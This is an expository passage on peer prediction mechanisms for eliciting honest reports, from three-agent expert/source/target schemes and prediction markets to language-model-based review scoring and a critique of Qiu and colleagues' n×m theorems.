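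Prelec returned to the subject in *Bilateral Bayesian Truth Serum: The n×m Signals Case* (2021), which MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists as work in progress. He posted it after the conference version of Schoenebeck and Yu's paper but developed it independently. It uses target payment and, as Witkowski and Parkes did for camera buyers, asks for forecasts before and after a signal arrives.

This timing requires one fewer agent, because Alice can forecast Bob's verdict before and after she reads the paper, and her own reading replaces Chloe's report. In the paper example, her forecast that Bob will say "good" starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.68 or 0.32. If the editor pays Bob the improvement in her forecast's log score, he gets 0.307 when his verdict agrees with Alice's and −0.446 when it doesn't. He averages 0.066 if he is honest and −0.205 if he lies.

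The difference, 0.271, is well above the 0.153 that the target loses by lying in the three-person mechanism, where Chloe's verdict partly repeats what Alice already knows. But the editor must reach Alice before she forms an opinion, as with Witkowski and Parkes's method.

### Choosing between source and target

Under the log score, the two mechanisms need the same assumptions and give the same guarantees, including the weaker guarantee for continuous signals. Both have a single-round version.

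Schoenebeck and Yu remark that with target payment everyone expects a non-negative payment if the editor assigns all three roles at random. As with source payment, this can fail when the agents differ. On the earlier panel in which Chloe is the weakest judge, she again expects −0.203 from taking each role once.

Under source payment, an editor who worries about infinite payments can switch to the Brier score. Under target payment, the switch is safe only if there are two possible answers, so on a five-star scale he has to keep the log score and handle forecasts close to zero another way.

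Paying the target can make better use of a crowd than paying the source. In the paper's example, a target who lies loses 0.153 if the source is a single reviewer and 0.560 if it is an unlimited crowd of honest reviewers, because the crowd makes the improved forecast much sharper. When the source is paid instead, a crowd weakens the incentive to be honest. Once Alice has seen a hundred other verdicts, Chloe's will hardly change Alice's forecast, so Chloe has little to lose by making it up.

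For this reason, Schoenebeck and Yu think target payment requires less of the expert, especially if the expert is an algorithm. Source payment requires her to be able to improve her forecast using one agent's report. With target payment, they argue, she only has to improve on her initial forecast, and she can use any amount of information to do so.

That condition is too weak. Suppose nine papers in ten are good, and Alice lazily gives an initial forecast of 0.5 every time but then thinks hard and gets the improved forecast exactly right. The improved forecast has a better average log score, −0.545 against −0.693. But subtracting the score of a constant 0.5 doesn't offset the advantage of saying the more common verdict, so if Bob saw "bad", he expects −0.582 for honestly saying "bad" and 0.296 for saying "good".

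Under source payment, Alice's laziness would not have weakened Chloe's incentive to be honest, because Chloe's report affects only the improved forecast. Target payment needs both forecasts to come from the same beliefs, so that the first equals the expert's expectation of the second. A careful Bayesian meets this requirement automatically, but a tired reviewer may not, and her pay gives her only a modest reason to try. In this example, replacing the right initial forecast with 0.5 lowers her pay by 0.134 on average.

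## Rings, chains and machine forecasters

Three reviewers can each give the editor a verdict by taking turns as expert, source and target. Schoenebeck and Yu extend this to any number of agents by arranging them in a ring. In the first round, each agent reports her signal and forecasts the report of the agent after her. In the second round, she sees the report of the agent before her and improves her forecast. Each agent therefore fills each role once.

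Suppose Dan and Eve join the panel, half of all papers are good, and the editor uses source payment. All five are honest, and everyone except Dan saw "good":

| Reviewer | Forecasts | Sees the report of | Pay as expert | Pay as source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob | Eve | −0.654 | 0.889 | 0.235 |
| Bob | Chloe | Alice | −0.654 | 1.971 | 1.317 |
| Chloe | Dan | Bob | −2.586 | 2.725 | 0.139 |
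| Dan | Eve | Chloe | −1.833 | 0.464 | −1.369 |
| Eve | Alice | Dan | −1.079 | 0.889 | −0.190 |

Dan would have scored 0.889 as a source, instead of 0.464, if he had said "good". But he reports before he knows anyone else's verdict, and because he saw "bad", he thinks Eve and Alice are more likely to have seen "bad" too. Lying would lower his score by 0.153 on average.

In the three-person mechanism the coin toss halved that loss, but in the ring every reviewer is certain to be a source, so the loss is no longer halved. A reviewer who guesses instead of reading also loses more, 0.076 as a source and another 0.100 as an expert, because she forecasts worse. If reading takes $10 worth of her time, the editor now needs a multiplier of 57 instead of 262. To make honest reading pay better than a pact to skip it, he needs 147 instead of 440. However, the ring requires a second round, which no reviewer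 can start until the one before her has reported.

### A market for peer review

*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, by Srinivasan and Morgenstern, proposes a plan for machine-learning conferences that centers on a ring of three. They argue that conferences receive too many submissions and that reviewers have little reason to work hard on them. They cite a 2014 experiment in which NeurIPS gave some of its submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on about 26% of those papers, compared with the 37.5% expected if they had decided at random.

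Authors in this market bid for a fixed number of review slots in an artificial currency, and everyone who wins a slot pays the highest losing bid. Researchers earn the currency by reviewing. A flat fee per review would let them earn it with careless work, so the conference pays them by peer prediction:

1. At least three reviewers score each paper on several criteria, ordered from the easiest to judge, such as clarity, to the hardest, such as overall quality.
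2. Starting with the easiest criterion, each reviewer forecasts a second reviewer's score, sees a third reviewer's score, and improves her forecast.
3. The conference pays her as an expert for both forecasts, and as a target for the improvement in someone else's forecast of her own score.

The order matters because a reviewer who has only skimmed the paper can still judge its clarity. Reviewers see the scores on easy criteria like clarity before they forecast each other's overall scores, so they earn money for an overall score only for the information it adds. The conference can weight the criteria so that the payment for each one covers the extra work of judging it.

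This design gives up some of the original guarantees. Alice has already seen Chloe's score on the first criterion when she makes her initial forecast for the second, so Chloe could influence that forecast. The usual source payment of −2 ln Q(t) would reward Chloe for making the forecast worse, so Srinivasan and Morgenstern drop that payment. Honesty remains a strict equilibrium, but they can't rule out dishonest equilibria with a higher total. They prove only that honest, thorough reviewing can be made to pay more than an equilibrium in which nobody makes an effort.

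The conference also has to know something about the prior to set the weights. In the paper example, with a single criterion, an honest reviewer averages −1.220 as an expert and 0.034 as a target. The target payment therefore needs about 36 times the weight of the expert payment for her to break even, and more to cover her time. Another practical problem is that newcomers have no currency to bid with. Srinivasan and Morgenstern suggest giving them a starting sum, and leave the whole plan to be tested by experiment.

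### Hanson's market scoring rule

Five reviewers in a ring produce ten forecasts but no joint answer. Robin Hanson's market scoring rule produces one. The organiser posts a public starting forecast, and each forecaster in turn replaces the current forecast with her own. When the outcome is known, each forecaster receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the one she replaced.

Suppose a replication will settle whether a paper is good. The forecast starts at 0.5. Alice saw "good" and moves it to 0.8, Bob also saw "good" and moves it to 0.941, and Chloe saw "bad" and moves it back to 0.8. With the log score they earn:

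| | Alice | Bob | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper is good | 0.470 | 0.163 | −0.163 | 0.470 |
| The paper is bad | −0.916 | −1.224 | 1.224 | −0.916 |

Chloe can't change the score of the forecast she replaces, so she does best by announcing what she believes. She thinks the paper is probably good, but she expects to earn 0.115 by lowering the forecast to 0.8.

The intermediate scores cancel out, so the organiser pays only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first's. With two outcomes and a starting forecast of 0.5, the organiser loses at most ln 2 = 0.693, however many people take part. On average, each forecaster earns an amount equal to the information her signal adds to the public forecast. For three honest reviewers, this is 0.193, 0.126 and 0.092 in order of arrival, so earlier reviewers earn more.

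### A late forecast in place of the outcome

Hanson's rule needs an outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecast instead. If that forecast gives probability r(ω) to each answer ω, a forecaster who changed the public forecast from q to q′ receives

Σ r(ω) ln [ q′(ω) / q(ω) ]

with the sum over the possible answers. This is the average of what Hanson's rule would pay if the outcome were drawn at random from the final forecast. If the final forecast in the example is 0.985, Alice earns 0.449, Bob earns 0.141 and Chloe loses 0.141.

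If Chloe is honest and later forecasters believe her, she expects the final forecast to equal her own on average, because a Bayesian can't predict which way new evidence will move her. Her expected pay is the same 0.115 as with a real outcome. But a lie moves the final forecast as well as her own, which can make lying profitable.

In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the forecast stands at 0.5, and a forecaster has a signal that leads her to believe the probability is either 0.49 or, rarely, 0.99. The next forecaster's signal changes the odds by only 1%. If she believes 0.49 and says so, her score against his forecast is −0.693. If she claims 0.99 instead, he believes her and announces about 0.99, which raises her score to −0.055. She therefore scores better by misleading him into a confident forecast than by reporting her uncertainty honestly.

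The remedy is to put enough independent information between a forecaster and the one who determines her pay. The market works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and each announce a new one.
2. After every forecast, the market closes with a small probability α.
3. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. The market scores everyone else against the final forecast.

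Nobody knows when the market will close, so each forecaster has to allow for the possibility that at least k others will follow her. To score about T people on average, the organiser sets α to 1/(T + k). With T = 20 and k = 6, the market closes after any given forecast with probability 1/26, and a forecaster has a 21% chance of receiving the flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues assume that forecasters are risk-neutral Bayesians with a common prior, and that they all know this about each other. Different signals must lead to different beliefs about the answer, and signals must be independent given the true answer. There must also be limits on how uninformative and how rare a signal can be. Under these assumptions and with a large enough k, honesty is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This means that at every point in the sequence, a forecaster who believes the earlier forecasts were honest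 does best to be honest too.

The number of later forecasters that guarantees this is any k above

[ 1 / −ln(1 − δ) ] × ln { ln((1−η)/η) × [ (1−η)/η − η/(1−η) ] / [ 8 (τη(1−η))² ] }

Here η is the lowest probability of any signal given either answer, and τ is the smallest gap between the log likelihood ratios of two signals. The quantity δ measures how well the least informative forecaster's signals separate the two answers. It equals 1 − Σ √( P(x | yes) P(x | no) ), where the sum is over the signals x.

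For reviewers who are right 80% of the time, δ and η are both 0.2 and τ is 2.77, so six later reviewers are enough. The formula can overestimate how many are needed. With the forecast at 0.5 and only one later reviewer, someone who saw "bad" expects 0.193 from reporting honestly and −0.027 from claiming "good". But k grows quickly as signals get weaker. If everyone after the forecaster in the 0.49 example were as badly informed as the first of them, the formula would give a k of about 1.6 million.

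The market also has other equilibria. If everyone always announces the same forecast, nobody improves on the one before, so everyone except the first forecaster earns zero. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that this removes the appeal of uninformative reports, but that holds only for the later forecasters. The first one earns ln 2 if everybody claims certainty and the forecast started at 0.5. Honest forecasters' combined earnings average less than that because they are rarely certain, so the result is weaker than strong truthfulness. Scoring everyone against the final forecast also matters, because if the market instead scored each person against the forecast an even number of places later, people could alternate between 0 and 1 and earn infinite amounts.

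The assumption of independent signals also excludes cases that the three-person mechanism handles. In the two-coin example, Alice's forecast is 0.5 whichever way her coin fell, so Chloe learns nothing from it. The market's advantage is that it combines what everyone knows into one forecast.

Lehmann calls the name a misnomer, because the method is closer to peer prediction in sequence than to a market. He also warns against reading too much into one apparent success. A conventional prediction market on replication studies got 75% of the outcomes right, and the researchers paid traders according to the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders expected to be paid according to real outcomes when they bet, so their accuracy is no evidence that people are honest when they know that no outcome is coming. Srinivasan and colleagues say empirical tests are the most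 important next step.

### A machine in the expert's place

Forecasting takes the most work in all these schemes. Schoenebeck and Yu suggest giving it to a learning algorithm, so that people would report only their verdicts. The editor would no longer have to pay the expert or worry about her honesty, but he would depend on the algorithm's forecasts being right.

Source payment requires only that the improved forecast of Bob's report be more accurate, on average, after Chloe's true report than it would be after any false one. But an algorithm trained on noisy data may hardly change its forecast after one extra report.

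Target payment avoids this by letting the algorithm use everyone's reports, but both forecasts must then come from the same beliefs. A programmer can ensure this more easily than a human reviewer can, by fitting one model to all the reports and deriving both forecasts from it.

An algorithm that hasn't read the paper can give stronger incentives than Alice. Like the forecaster in Prelec's two-person version, who hasn't read the paper yet, the algorithm has no verdict of its own that Chloe's could repeat. Chloe therefore loses 0.271 by lying, instead of the 0.153 she would lose with Alice.

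That assumes the algorithm correctly models how Chloe's reports relate to Bob's for this particular paper. Schoenebeck and Yu describe two people who agree about dramas and always disagree about comedies. Suppose seven films in ten are dramas, and each person likes half the films of either kind. An algorithm given only ratings learns that the two agree 70% of the time. When the film is a comedy and Chloe likes it, an honest report leads the algorithm to give Bob a 0.7 chance of liking it, although he certainly doesn't. She scores ln 0.3 = −1.204 for honesty and ln 0.7 = −0.357 for a lie. A human expert who had watched the film would not have made this mistake. The obvious fix is to give the algorithm the film as well as the ratings.

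### Learning the relation from many tasks

A large group of methods uses no forecasts and instead estimates how reports are related from many similar questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced this approach in 2013 for questions with two possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues extended it to questions with more than two in 2016, with a method called correlated agreement.

Suppose Alice and Bob each rate several papers "good" or "bad". Under correlated agreement, Alice earns a point whenever they give the same paper the same verdict, and loses a point whenever her verdict on one paper matches his verdict on another. If both always say "good", the points cancel. Now suppose nine papers in ten are good and Alice saw "bad" for one of them. Bob says "bad" about that paper with probability 0.385, and about a random other paper with probability 0.26, so she expects to gain 0.125 points by honestly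 saying "bad" and to lose 0.125 by saying "good". With more than two answers, any pair of answers that occurs together more often than by chance counts as a match.

The organiser therefore has to know which pairs those are. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) points out that when people differ from one another, the organiser needs an accurate estimate for each pair of agents. A later version of correlated agreement needs less data because it sorts agents into clusters.

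These methods also require the questions to be alike. Kong and Schoenebeck take this to mean that an agent can't tell one question from another before she receives her signal. Schoenebeck and Yu add that she must use the same strategy on each question. Both conditions are reasonable for a pile of images to label, but not for a survey that asks about a debate and then about the respondent's health. The film example is a problem too, since a viewer knows she is rating a comedy. An expert's forecast, by contrast, applies to one question at a time.

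How many questions does it take? As Aznag and colleagues showed, three are too few for a useful measure that neither agent can raise by garbling. With two possible answers and four or five questions, they prove that exactly one such measure works, apart from multiples of it. This is Kong's determinant mutual information:

16 × [ P(good, good) P(bad, bad) − P(good, bad) P(bad, good) ]²

In the paper example, the payment equals 16 × (0.34² − 0.16²)² = 0.130. If Alice picks her verdict at random half the time, the difference in brackets halves, so the payment falls by three quarters.

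With four papers, the rule that gives the right average with the least variation pays Alice and Bob 8/3 each if they agree on all four, with two verdicts of each kind. They receive the same if they disagree on all four, twice in each direction, because consistent disagreement is just as informative. If each of the four combinations of verdicts occurs once, they each lose 4/3. In all other cases they get nothing, which happens to honest reviewers 84% of the time.

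With six questions, other measures become possible, including one that pays slightly more when the verdicts are unevenly split. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) notes that the determinant method works with 2n questions when there are n possible answers, so a five-star scale requires ten. Few conference reviewers read ten papers that a colleague has also read. On a longer scale, the method can also miss real agreement. If two of the five ratings give the same information about a colleague's rating, the determinant is zero and nobody earns anything, however well the reviewers agree otherwise.

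Measures based on a proper scoring rule, like those in the expert mechanisms, don't have this weakness. But Aznag and colleagues prove that no fixed number of questions is enough to estimate any of them without bias. If the number can vary, an average of three questions is enough for the measure based on the Brier score. The fastest procedure sometimes keeps asking until an agent repeats her first answer, and pays her more the longer this takes, so an agent who understands it can keep raising her payment by not repeating that answer. A slower procedure doesn't tie the payment to the number of questions. It takes an average of three questions when there are two possible answers and six when there are five.

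### Forecasting one written review from another

All the methods so far need short answers, because nobody could list the probability of every review that a colleague might write, and no set of past reviews is large enough to show how often two particular texts occur together. But a language model assigns a probability to any text. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore returns to the 2005 method and uses a language model for the forecast that the designer had to compute from a known prior.

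Their basic mechanism rewards a review for how much it helps the model predict another review of the same paper. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in Bob's review gives the probability of the whole review. The organiser can calculate this probability with and without Chloe's review in the prompt. Chloe's score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If her review raises the probability of the word "unconvincing" in Bob's review from 0.02 to 0.10, that word adds ln 5 ≈ 1.61 to her score.

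Written reviews have an advantage over star ratings here, because a review usually reveals what kind of paper or film it is about. A model that reads Chloe's review of a comedy can tell that the film is a comedy, which the learner in the film example could not. But two reviews can also resemble each other because they share a style or both repeat the abstract. Lu and colleagues have a language model summarise and rephrase the reviews before comparing them. A second version of the mechanism rewards a review only for what it adds to a synopsis of the paper.

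They prove that thorough, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the model's forecasts are accurate enough. To see whether existing models were good enough to be useful, they scored reviews from the ICLR machine-learning conference and from Yelp, a website for customer reviews. In one test they removed information from the reviews in two ways, and the average score fell significantly on both datasets. In another they replaced human reviews of ICLR papers with reviews by GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5. Scores fell significantly in both cases, and fell further for GPT-3.5. The version with the synopsis penalised the machine-written reviews more heavily.

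These early results date from when GPT-4 was among the best models available. Lu and colleagues remark that their work would be largely superfluous if machine reviews were better than careful human ones, and models have improved greatly since. The tests also compared existing texts, and no reviewer was trying to earn a high score. The results therefore support the claim that the scores track quality, but provide little evidence of how people would write if their pay depended on the scores.

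*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) uses the same calculation to grade language models. Its measure, GEM, averages the gain in log probability over many tasks, with a model's answer in Chloe's place and a reference answer in Bob's. The reference doesn't have to be correct, because the average is meant to estimate the mutual information between the two sets of answers.

How good the estimate is depends on the forecasting model. Write P for the true probabilities and Q for the model's, with X for the answer being graded and Y for the reference. The average gain is then

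I(X;Y) + D( P(Y) ‖ Q(Y) ) − average of D( P(Y | x) ‖ Q(Y | x) )

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the average is over the answers x. Errors in the improved forecast lower the measure, as one would expect, but errors in the initial forecast raise it. A model that has no idea what to expect until it sees an example of a review will therefore credit almost any review with information, simply for showing what reviews look like.

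## Many participants and many experts

In the three-person mechanism, Alice forecasts one person's answer (the target) from another's (the source). Qiu and colleagues repeat this forecast over a pool of answers. They divide the agents into n participants, who answer the question, and m experts, who only make forecasts. Each participant serves in turn as source and as target. The agents can be people or machines, but the main aim is to grade and train language models on questions whose answers nobody can check.

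### Who can predict whom

In slides on the method, Qiu and colleagues begin with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3 until it is back where it started. How many times does it turn? The answer is 4, though most people say 3, the ratio of the radii. The small circle would turn three times along a straight line of length 6π, the circumference of the large circle, and bending that line back into a circle adds one more turn. The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, the American college entrance test, and the person who set it got it wrong.

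The next question on the slides is what a randomly chosen person in the room would say. Someone who has worked out that the answer is 4 can see the trap and predicts that others will say 3. Someone who has fallen into it says 3 and expects everyone else to say the same. An organiser who can't do the puzzle can still tell whom to believe, because only the first person correctly predicts the other's answer. The general idea is that a better-informed reasoner can simulate a worse-informed one, but not vice versa.

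This test assumes that people are honest, share a prior and reason as Bayesians. Suppose the organiser rewards Alice for predicting Bob's answer and for giving an answer that Bob fails to predict. She can forecast Bob honestly but answer the puzzle at random. If she picks a whole number from 1 to 10, Bob has a one in ten chance of predicting it, however good he is at geometry.

The remedy in the slides is to stop asking participants for forecasts. They only answer the puzzle, and a separate expert forecasts each answer with and without seeing another participant's answer. A random answer now earns Alice nothing, because it doesn't help the expert predict Bob's. The expert has to be honest too, so the organiser pays her for accuracy.

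### Algorithm 1

Qiu and colleagues turn this into a procedure that works as follows:

1. Every participant answers the question.
2. The organiser picks a source s, a target t and an expert j.
3. The expert states the probability of the target's answer Aₜ, once without the source's answer Aₛ and once with it.
4. The organiser adds ln Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − ln Pⱼ(Aₜ) to the source's score, and ln Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) + ln Pⱼ(Aₜ) to the expert's.
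5. He repeats steps 2 to 4 for every combination of source, target and expert.

With n participants and m experts, there are n²m rounds, or 50 for five participants and two experts. Participants earn nothing as targets, but each gives a single answer that is used in both roles, so she can't take care only when she is a source.

Suppose the expert can't solve puzzles like the one about the circles but knows how people do on them. In half of them, the obvious answer is right and everyone gives it. The other half are traps, where 70% of people give the obvious answer and 30% find the right one. For this puzzle, "3" is the obvious answer and "4" is the only alternative. The possible outcomes of a round are:

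| Source says | Target says | Initial forecast | Improved forecast | Source gets | Expert gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.876 | 0.031 | −0.294 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.124 | −0.194 | −3.988 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.7 | −0.194 | −0.519 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.693 | −3.101 |

A participant who has found the trap knows that 70% of the others will say 3. She still expects 0.072 from each of them if she says 4, and −0.037 if she says 3. Her "4" reveals that the puzzle is a trap, which doubles the expert's probability of another "4" and lowers the probability of a "3" by less than a fifth. Someone who has fallen into the trap expects 0.003 from saying 3 and −0.085 from saying 4, so he also does best by answering honestly.

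A scoring rule with good incentives can still rank the answers to a single question badly. If three of ten participants find the answer, they score 0.027 each and the other seven score −0.398. If only two find it, they score −0.860 each, below the other eight, who score −0.174. This matters for training because Qiu and colleagues use the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question as examples of what a model should and shouldn't write.

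The slides contain a simplified rule that adds up the expert's improved probabilities without taking logarithms or subtracting the initial forecast. If used literally, this rule would have the same fault as the linear score. A participant who had found the trap would expect more from each other participant for saying 3 (0.65) than for saying 4 (0.58).

### Where the asymmetry comes from

When one participant says 3 and another says 4, each earns −0.194 from the other. The two scores are always equal if the expert's forecasts come from a single prior, so such an expert could never rank two participants. The same symmetry keeps the target honest in Target Differential Peer Prediction. Under the assumptions of Qiu and colleagues' theorem, each answer helps the expert predict the other equally, which contradicts their statement that a less informed source cannot help the expert predict a more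 informed target. With three or more participants, a well-informed participant can still score higher than a poorly informed one, because her answer is more useful for predicting a third participant's answer.

Real experts are not so consistent. Qiu and colleagues give a worked example in which a language model is the expert and three others answer a legal question. One of them, Eve, answers deceptively. The scores are:

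| Source | Target: Ruth | Target: Grace | Target: Eve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 15.9 | 14.8 | 4.2 | 34.9 |
| Grace | 1.3 | 24.3 | 8.2 | 33.8 |
| Eve | −16.4 | −5.0 | 4.7 | −16.7 |

The −16.4 is the change in the log probability of the target's answer, from −309.0 without Eve's answer to −325.4 with it. If the expert's forecasts came from one prior, Ruth would also get −16.4 when Eve is the target, but she gets 4.2. The honest answers improve the forecast of Eve's answer, but her answer makes the forecasts of theirs worse. The slides show the same pattern, but here it comes from the expert's inconsistency, so the theorems can't explain it.

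The table also scores each participant for helping to predict her own answer, because step 5 includes rounds in which source and target are the same. The proofs leave these rounds out, and an organiser should too. An ideal expert who has just seen an answer is certain of it, so the participant would earn −ln P(Aₛ), which is a bonus for giving an unusual answer. In the puzzle, the bonus is 1.897 for "4" and 0.163 for "3". Someone who believes the answer is 3 would then gain by saying 4, unless there were at least 20 other participants to outweigh the bonus. In the legal example, leaving these rounds out gives Eve −21.4, Ruth 19.0 and Grace 9.5, which doesn't change their order.

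### Theorem 1

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior over the answers that the participants privately hold. The organiser needn't know this prior. The set of possible answers must be finite but can be very large, such as all texts of up to 1,024 characters. A participant is honest if she reports the answer she holds.

The organiser pays each participant her score divided by nm, and each expert her score divided by n². Qiu and colleagues state that it is then a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff.

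The experts are honest because the log score is proper. For the participants, the proof follows the three-agent case. If everyone else is honest, a lie lowers a participant's expected score by an average of Kullback-Leibler divergences for each target and expert. These divergences are never negative, so no lie can raise her expected score.

This shows only that lying can't help. Showing that it hurts requires a relevance condition, which the theorem doesn't include. If the participants' answers were unrelated, every report would earn zero. The condition can be simpler than the one Schoenebeck and Yu use, because the experts have no signals of their own. Any two answers a participant might hold need only lead to different forecasts for at least one other participant. But without signals, the experts can't use relations that only a third signal reveals, as in the example where Bob sees whether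 Alice's and Chloe's coins match.

The second half of the theorem compares equilibria. If everyone is honest, a participant earns the mutual information between her answer and each target's. In any other equilibrium she earns the mutual information between their reports, which can't be larger, by the data-processing inequality. So no participant earns more in another equilibrium than in the honest one, though relabellings tie with it. This is stronger than the three-agent theorem, which guarantees only that honesty maximises the total, so an individual reviewer could prefer that everyone always say "good".

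### The missing factor of three

Each participant has this guarantee because the organiser subtracts the initial score once. Schoenebeck and Yu subtract it three times, so that the payments of source, target and expert add up to twice the improvement in the forecast. With a single subtraction, they add up to

2 ln Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ)

which measures how predictable the answers are. In the puzzle, the total for a round averages −0.819 if everyone is honest and is zero if all participants always say 3. With the factor of three, honesty would average 0.027 and the constant answer would still get zero.

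Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they give up the guarantee about the total to get a more stable measure. The legal example shows why they might want to. With the factor of three, Eve's −16.4 would become −325.4 + 927.0 = 601.6, and nearly all of that number would reflect how long and surprising the target's answer was. The extra amount wouldn't change what a source should report, since she can't affect that amount. But it would distort the ranking if the organiser leaves out the rounds in which a participant is her own target. The participant who wrote the longest answer would tend to fall behind, because everyone else would receive the large bonus for it.

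The statement that honesty is the best equilibrium "for any agent" is false for experts, and the proof compares payoffs for participants only. An expert in the puzzle averages −0.832 per round when everyone is honest. If all participants always say 3, she forecasts that with certainty and gets zero, the maximum log score. Any other set of fixed answers gives her the same score, because she scores higher when the answers are more predictable.

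This makes no difference to the tests that Qiu and colleagues ran, because they neither paid nor trained the experts. They mention the expert scores as a safeguard for a time when even weak models can't be trusted, and the slides list training participants and experts together as future work. An organiser who did that would reward the experts for predictable answers, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the system as a whole would settle on honesty.

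### When priors differ

Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of a shared prior the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice, since people have different life experiences and models learn from different data. Their second theorem drops this assumption. Instead, each participant and each expert has her own prior, drawn independently from the same population of priors. This allows agents to disagree, but it rules out separate groups whose priors come from different populations.

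For example, suppose half of all reviewers think that nine in ten papers are good, and the other half think that only one in ten is. As before, all reviewers agree that a reviewer reaches the right verdict with probability 0.8. The first half therefore expect a colleague to say "good" with probability 0.74, and the second half with probability 0.26.

The theorem requires two limits on how extreme the priors can be. The first concerns how strongly any one prior links two participants' answers. For every prior Q in the population and every pair of answers a and b from two different participants,

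| ln [ Q(a, b) / ( Q(a) Q(b) ) ] | ≤ I₀

The quantity inside the bars is the pointwise mutual information, whose average is the ordinary mutual information. The other limit concerns how far two agents can disagree about a single answer. For any two priors P and Q in the population,

| ln [ P(a) / Q(a) ] | ≤ L₀

In the reviewer example, I₀ is 0.392, which comes from two reviewers agreeing on the verdict their camp considers rare. L₀ is ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.046.

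Qiu and colleagues suggest that both bounds hold on a multiple-choice question if everyone gives each option a probability of at least 1%. This minimum must also apply to forecasts made after seeing someone else's answer, because if two participants are sure to agree, the probability that they differ is zero and I₀ is infinite, however evenly probability is spread across the options. If the minimum applies to every forecast, both bounds are at most 4.6 with four options.

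### Algorithm 2

The second theorem needs a small change to the scoring. For each source and target, the organiser first averages the experts' initial forecasts and their improved forecasts, and only then takes logarithms. He can weight the experts equally or give some more say than others. If p is the average improved probability of the target's answer and q the average initial one, the source gets

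ln p − ln q

The experts' own scores don't change, and the rounds in which a participant is her own target disappear.

Suppose there is one expert from each camp of reviewers, and source and target both say "good". The first expert's forecast rises from 0.74 to 0.784, and the second's from 0.26 to 0.385. Algorithm 1 scores each expert's forecasts separately, giving the source 0.057 and 0.392, or 0.225 on average. Algorithm 2 averages the experts' forecasts first, to 0.5 and 0.584, and gives the source 0.156. Averaging first also protects the source from a single expert who gives the target's answer a probability close to zero, since the other experts' forecasts keep the average up.

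### How large the pool must be

By Theorem 2, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts. The organiser chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. Then, with probability 1 − δ, no participant can gain more than ε in average score per target by lying while the others are honest. This also holds when participants have different beliefs about the population of priors, because a participant's best reply depends only on her own beliefs about the others.

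The theorem requires large numbers of participants and experts. With both bounds equal to 1, an error of 0.1, a failure chance of 0.05 and four possible answers, its formula gives about 1,474 of each, and scoring one question would take 3.2 billion rounds. Both numbers grow with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, so for free text they grow in proportion to the length. For texts of up to 1,024 characters, the formula gives about 1.6 million of each. The largest pool in Qiu and colleagues' main tests has 16 participants.

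Even these figures are optimistic for text, because they assume a bound of 1. In the legal example, one answer changed the log probability of another by 16.4.

An error of 0.1 may also be too large when answers are short. In the puzzle, an honest participant averages 0.013 from each of the others, while one who tosses a coin between 3 and 4 averages −0.032. Thinking therefore earns only 0.045 more than guessing, so a guarantee that lying gains at most 0.1 is weak. With long answers, a single pair can be worth ten points or more, so the same error would be negligible, but the pool would have to be enormous.

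### Gaps in the proof

The proof and the theorem disagree about the size of the pool. In the theorem, the size is proportional to 1/ε, apart from a logarithm. The proof rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. From this it derives the requirement

(16 L₀ / ε²) × ln( L₀/ε² + 1/δ )

With the same numbers as before, that is about 7,660. The square matters more as the error shrinks, because halving ε roughly quadruples the requirement instead of doubling it. One would expect a square from Hoeffding's inequality, so the theorem probably understates the required pool size. The expression in the proof also omits the number of possible answers, which the theorem includes.

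Another problem, which a larger pool can't fix, is that the proof and Algorithm 2 use different averages. The proof needs the experts' average forecast to approach a central prior P̄, defined as the geometric mean of the priors in the population (the logarithm of P̄ is the average of their logarithms). But Algorithm 2 takes an arithmetic average of probabilities, which approaches the arithmetic mean as the number of experts grows. In the reviewer example, the arithmetic mean of 0.74 and 0.26 is 0.5, while the geometric mean is 0.439. The geometric mean for "bad" is also 0.439, so the two probabilities don't add up to 1.

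When source and target both say "good", the source scores 0.156 under Algorithm 2 with an unlimited pool of experts from the two camps, but 0.225 with the central prior used in the proof. The gap of 0.069 exceeds the ε/2 = 0.05 allowed at this step of the proof. Averaging logarithms, as Algorithm 1 does, would close the gap, but Qiu and colleagues introduced Algorithm 2 because the theorem doesn't apply directly to Algorithm 1.

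The most serious difficulty is how the proof handles participants' priors. It first assumes that every participant's prior equals P̄, then drops this assumption by averaging over many participants. But each participant decides what to report using her own prior, and averaging over many participants doesn't change that.

Suppose Chloe belongs to the camp that thinks nine papers in ten are good, and she sees "bad". She still expects each colleague to say "good" with probability 0.615. An unlimited pool of experts, half from each camp, would forecast "good" with probability 0.416 if she reports "bad" and 0.584 if she reports "good". The second forecast is closer to what she believes, so she expects to gain 0.078 per colleague by lying. With one expert drawn at random from the two camps, she would expect to gain 0.094, so adding experts reduces her incentive to lie only slightly.

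Chloe expects to see "bad" about a quarter of the time, so always saying "good" gains her 0.020 per colleague on average. That is within an error of 0.1, but no pool can reduce it to 0.01. If the theorem means that honesty is nearly the best strategy for each participant given her own beliefs, it can't hold for every error the organiser might choose.

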